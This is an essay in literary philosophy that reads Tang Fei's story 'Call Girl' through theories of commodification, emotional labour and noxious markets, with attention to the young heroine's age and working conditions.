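Someone has to supply an experience before anyone can buy it, but Nozick's thought experiment leaves this person out. In 1974, he tells readers to "ignore problems such as who will service the machines" if everyone plugs in. He mentions businesses that research the library of experiences, but doesn't describe customers paying them. In the 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and novelists and psychologists improve the library, apparently also without pay.

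These omissions are reasonable. Nozick wanted to know whether anything matters to us besides how our lives feel, and a large bill or an exhausted technician would give people an irrelevant reason to refuse. Buscicchi contrasts the kindly aliens with the film *The Matrix*, where machines have enslaved the people they keep in a simulation, so viewers also react to the exploitation. A customer could also exploit a provider, rather than being exploited by one as in the film, but Nozick's thought experiment includes no provider who could be exploited.

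Elsewhere in the same book, Nozick does describe a paid experience with a performer. Basketball fans each put twenty-five cents of their ticket money in a box for the star player, Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season rich. Nozick argues that this wrongs nobody, since everyone paid willingly. Xiaoyi's trade is closer to this example than to the tank, because it has a price and a seller with a rare talent.

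"Call Girl" also has a worker who vanishes. In the full text in Liu's anthology, the client's chauffeur wears a spotless uniform and new white gloves. When the experience begins, the chauffeur disappears, and the client stretches his legs through the front seat and finds he is much more comfortable. Soon Xiaoyi is sitting in an armchair where the driver's seat was. Later she says she doesn't have enough computing capacity to call the sea, so she sounds like both the machine and the person who services it.

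### Smiling for a living

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild opens *The Managed Heart* (1983) with a seven-year-old boy who worked sixteen hours a day in an English wallpaper factory, a case that Marx had used in *Capital*. Hochschild compares him with a modern flight attendant, who also does physical work, pushing heavy meal carts, but must seem glad to see the passengers as well. Hochschild calls this emotional labour, which means managing one's own feelings, as part of a paid job, to produce a state of mind in others. Some workers only change their expression, while others try to make themselves feel what the job requires. Hochschild worries that workers may become estranged from their feelings, as the boy might from an arm he used like a piece of machinery.

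In one of Hochschild's anecdotes, a passenger asks a flight attendant why she isn't smiling. She tells him to smile first, and when he does, she tells him to hold it for fifteen hours.

Xiaoyi's practised smile, her flirting and her patience when the client can't say what he wants are all emotional labour, but that is only part of her job. A flight attendant's warmth is much of what the airline is selling, whereas Xiaoyi's client gets a dog or a sea whatever her mood. Her hands are ice-cold when she starts, and the whistling in her chest sounds like sand running through an hourglass. That strain is closer to the boy's. Hochschild was also writing about employers who train and supervise their workers' feelings, but Xiaoyi has no employer to order her to smile or send her home.

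### Valuing things in the wrong way

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to some sales because of the attitudes they involve. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that different things should be valued in different ways. We love our children, respect strangers, appreciate paintings and use screwdrivers. Markets suit things we merely use. Buyers and sellers can deal with each other impersonally, the seller caters to wants without asking whether they are good ones, and a dissatisfied customer leaves instead of arguing. Anderson thinks people go wrong when they apply these norms to something that deserves love or respect. Her examples include prostitution and commercial surrogacy, in which a couple pays a woman to bear a child for them.

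None of the philosophers in this debate discusses "Call Girl", so applying their arguments to the story is interpretation. The client behaves like Anderson's typical buyer. Once he has room for his legs, he reflects that he has paid and may as well enjoy himself, since that is part of the deal. He turns down more than twenty dogs without giving a reason, and Xiaoyi doesn't ask for one. The puppy supports Anderson's argument best, because it needs somebody to love it and the client treats it as a sample.

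People buy puppies from breeders every day, though, and go on to love them. Stories are an even harder case for Anderson, since readers have paid for novels for centuries without losing the ability to appreciate them. She can accept much of this, because she allows that artists and other professionals may take money and still follow the standards of their craft. Her concern is whether people can still value something properly once it has a price. The client seems to do so at the bottom of the sea, where he wants to stay even though he can't own the sea or use it.

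### Satz's four tests

Debra Satz, another American philosopher, argues in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010) that the main fault of "noxious markets" is that they undermine the conditions people need to relate as equals. She disagrees with arguments like Anderson's, which hold that the main fault of these markets is that they "represent inferior ways of valuing goods".

Satz asks whether anyone in the market has very weak knowledge or agency or is extremely vulnerable, and whether the trade seriously harms individuals or society. According to *Satz' Account of Noxious Markets* (2013), a blog post, these are rough guidelines, not strict conditions. A high score on one of them can be enough to make a market look noxious.

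**Weak agency.** Satz (2023) says that agency is weak when people lack relevant information about a trade, as they may when buying a used car. In "Call Girl", the client lacks this information. He is about to give up the rest of his life, and when he asks what happened to Xiaoyi's earlier customers, he gets only a smile. Agency can also be weak when somebody else makes the bargain. Satz gives the example of child labour, where parents bargain on behalf of their children (*I am Debra Satz, co-host of the ‘Philosophy Talk’ radio show*). Xiaoyi makes her own bargains and brings the money home to a mother who asks nothing. She is therefore freer than a child whose parents send her to a factory, but she may still be too young to judge what years of this work will do to her.

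**Vulnerability.** Satz uses this term for people so poor or desperate that they will accept almost any terms of sale. Xiaoyi sets her own terms, and the story never says whether she and her mother could live without the money. She doesn't seem to crave luxury either, since she turns down rides to school in a classmate's family BMW. But she is vulnerable in a different way, as a girl alone with strange men, and she frowns when she sees that her client in the story has brought a driver.

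**Harm to individuals.** In the full text, the car comes for Xiaoyi after the last morning class, while other pupils are queuing for lunch, and not after school as Tilton has it. She gets out at six, apparently having missed a meal and an afternoon's lessons. If this happens often, she is losing much of her education. Crooked Timber's *Roth and Satz on repugnant/noxious markets* (2012) illustrates Satz's idea of harm with a market that fuels a civil war, so missing one lunch and one afternoon of school would hardly count. Years of missed school might, and so might the disappearance of the client, especially if anyone depended on him.

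**Harm to society.** As Crooked Timber explains, Satz asks here whether people can deal with one another "without having to beg or to push others around". One girl with a whistle that nobody else can work is unlikely to change this for a whole society. But Satz objects to prostitution largely because of its effect on women's standing, and Xiaoyi's trade looks like prostitution to onlookers. Her classmate Pingping asks whether the men are all old, whether they are richer than her own father and how much they pay each time. Although Xiaoyi isn't selling sex, her classmates may still be learning that a rich man can hire a schoolgirl.

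The trade does worst on harm to individuals and weak agency, which could be enough for Satz to call it noxious. She wouldn't support a ban for this reason alone, because a ban can leave the people in a noxious market worse off.

### If she did it for nothing

In *Markets without Limits*, Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that markets don't introduce wrongs that weren't already there. According to a 2017 review, also titled *Markets Without Limits*, their central thesis is that people may do for money whatever they may do for free. They allow some incidental limits. For instance, someone who has promised to give away a guitar can't then sell it, but this doesn't show that guitars shouldn't be for sale. They also accept restrictions on how people buy and sell.

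Brennan and Jaworski call arguments like Anderson's "semiotic" because they are objections to what a sale expresses. They reply that the meaning of money is largely a matter of convention, and that a society that sees an insult in a useful and otherwise harmless trade has a reason to change the convention.

Brennan and Jaworski's argument, applied to Xiaoyi, would start by taking away the money. If she brought the man to the sea as a present, she would still get cold and miss school, and he still wouldn't go home. If the paid afternoon was wrong, the free one seems wrong for the same reasons, so the payment isn't what makes it wrong. Brennan and Jaworski could then suggest better rules for the trade. Xiaoyi might have to tell clients what happened to earlier ones, and a client who wanted to stay for good might have to wait a day before deciding. She already has one such rule, a limit of one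 visit per client.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks payment taints the stories, but a weaker account of what payment does to Xiaoyi. If she were doing the man a favour, she might well stop once the car was full of dogs and she was shivering. But he is paying by the hour and plainly wants her to hurry. Money can lead people to keep doing something that is harmless in small amounts until it hurts them. Brennan and Jaworski could answer that overwork is bad whether or not anyone pays for it, and that a rule could limit her hours. That seems right, but it leaves most of the difficult moral questions to the rules, which their thesis hardly covers.

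### The difference her age makes

One obvious rule would be that the seller must be an adult, which Xiaoyi is not. Nozick, too, specified adults when he complained in 1974 that a socialist society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults".

Objecting to her terms of sale doesn't require a theory of commodification. Suppose she sold something dull on the same terms, such as help with geography homework. Strange men would collect her at lunchtime and keep her in a car until six, paying by the hour while she grew cold and tired, and her mother would take the money without asking where she had been.

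Chinese law is similar. Regulations from 2002 forbid children under sixteen to run their own businesses and forbid employers to hire them. Arts and sports organisations may recruit young performers and athletes if a parent consents. This exception is the closest the rules come to covering a professional storyteller, but Xiaoyi doesn't work for an organisation, and her mother's silence hardly counts as consent.

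If Xiaoyi were thirty-five and working from the sleek office that Tilton imagines, most of the objections to her work would disappear. She could weigh her tiredness against the pay, as nurses and deep-sea divers do. The client's fate would still be troubling, but that concerns what he knows and what he is buying.

Brennan and Jaworski can agree that Xiaoyi's age matters. A child's permission doesn't make it acceptable for a grown man to exhaust her for free, so on their principle, paying her doesn't make it acceptable either. Some paid work by children is harmless, as Satz accepts, and few people would mind if Xiaoyi were paid to tell stories to a neighbour's children on Saturdays. But a child's consent excuses much less strain and danger than an adult's does, and Xiaoyi's work involves a lot of both.

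### Three different complaints

Xiaoyi's trade looks like prostitution, so readers can easily confuse three complaints about it: that experiences should not be for sale at all, that she in particular should not be selling them, and that the sale spoils the experience.

The story offers little support for the idea that nobody should sell experiences. Xiaoyi tells the client that most people are easier to satisfy, so her usual customer presumably goes home with a dog, and nothing suggests that this harms him or the dog. García Arranz's reading of the story as a metaphor for consumption doesn't require a ban either, because it criticises the buyer's appetite, and he could be just as hard to please if the experiences were free.

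The text gives much more support to the complaint about the seller. Xiaoyi is young and exhausted, and the narrator says early on that she doesn't generally like talking to anyone except "them", and that they never come to her school. "They" could be the clients, or the stories, as "they" seems to mean in the last lines. If they are the stories, she is selling the only company she enjoys. When she tells the client that people take the stories away, she is explaining her business, but she is also describing a loss, since she has no friends.

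The objection in *That's* to the story's sexualised heroine is about how Tang Fei presents Xiaoyi, and it would still apply if Xiaoyi sold nothing.

It is harder to say whether selling the stories spoils them. They take the shape of dogs partly so that people will accept them, which resembles adapting a product to its market, but a story in the form of a dog isn't obviously worse than one in the form of a sea. The client's browsing spoils his enjoyment of the puppy, because he is wondering what else Xiaoyi has, but it doesn't make the puppy any worse. If the sale harms any of the stories, it may be the ones he rejects. More than twenty dogs sit quietly in the car, looking at Xiaoyi and waiting, and Tang Fei never tells us what becomes of them.
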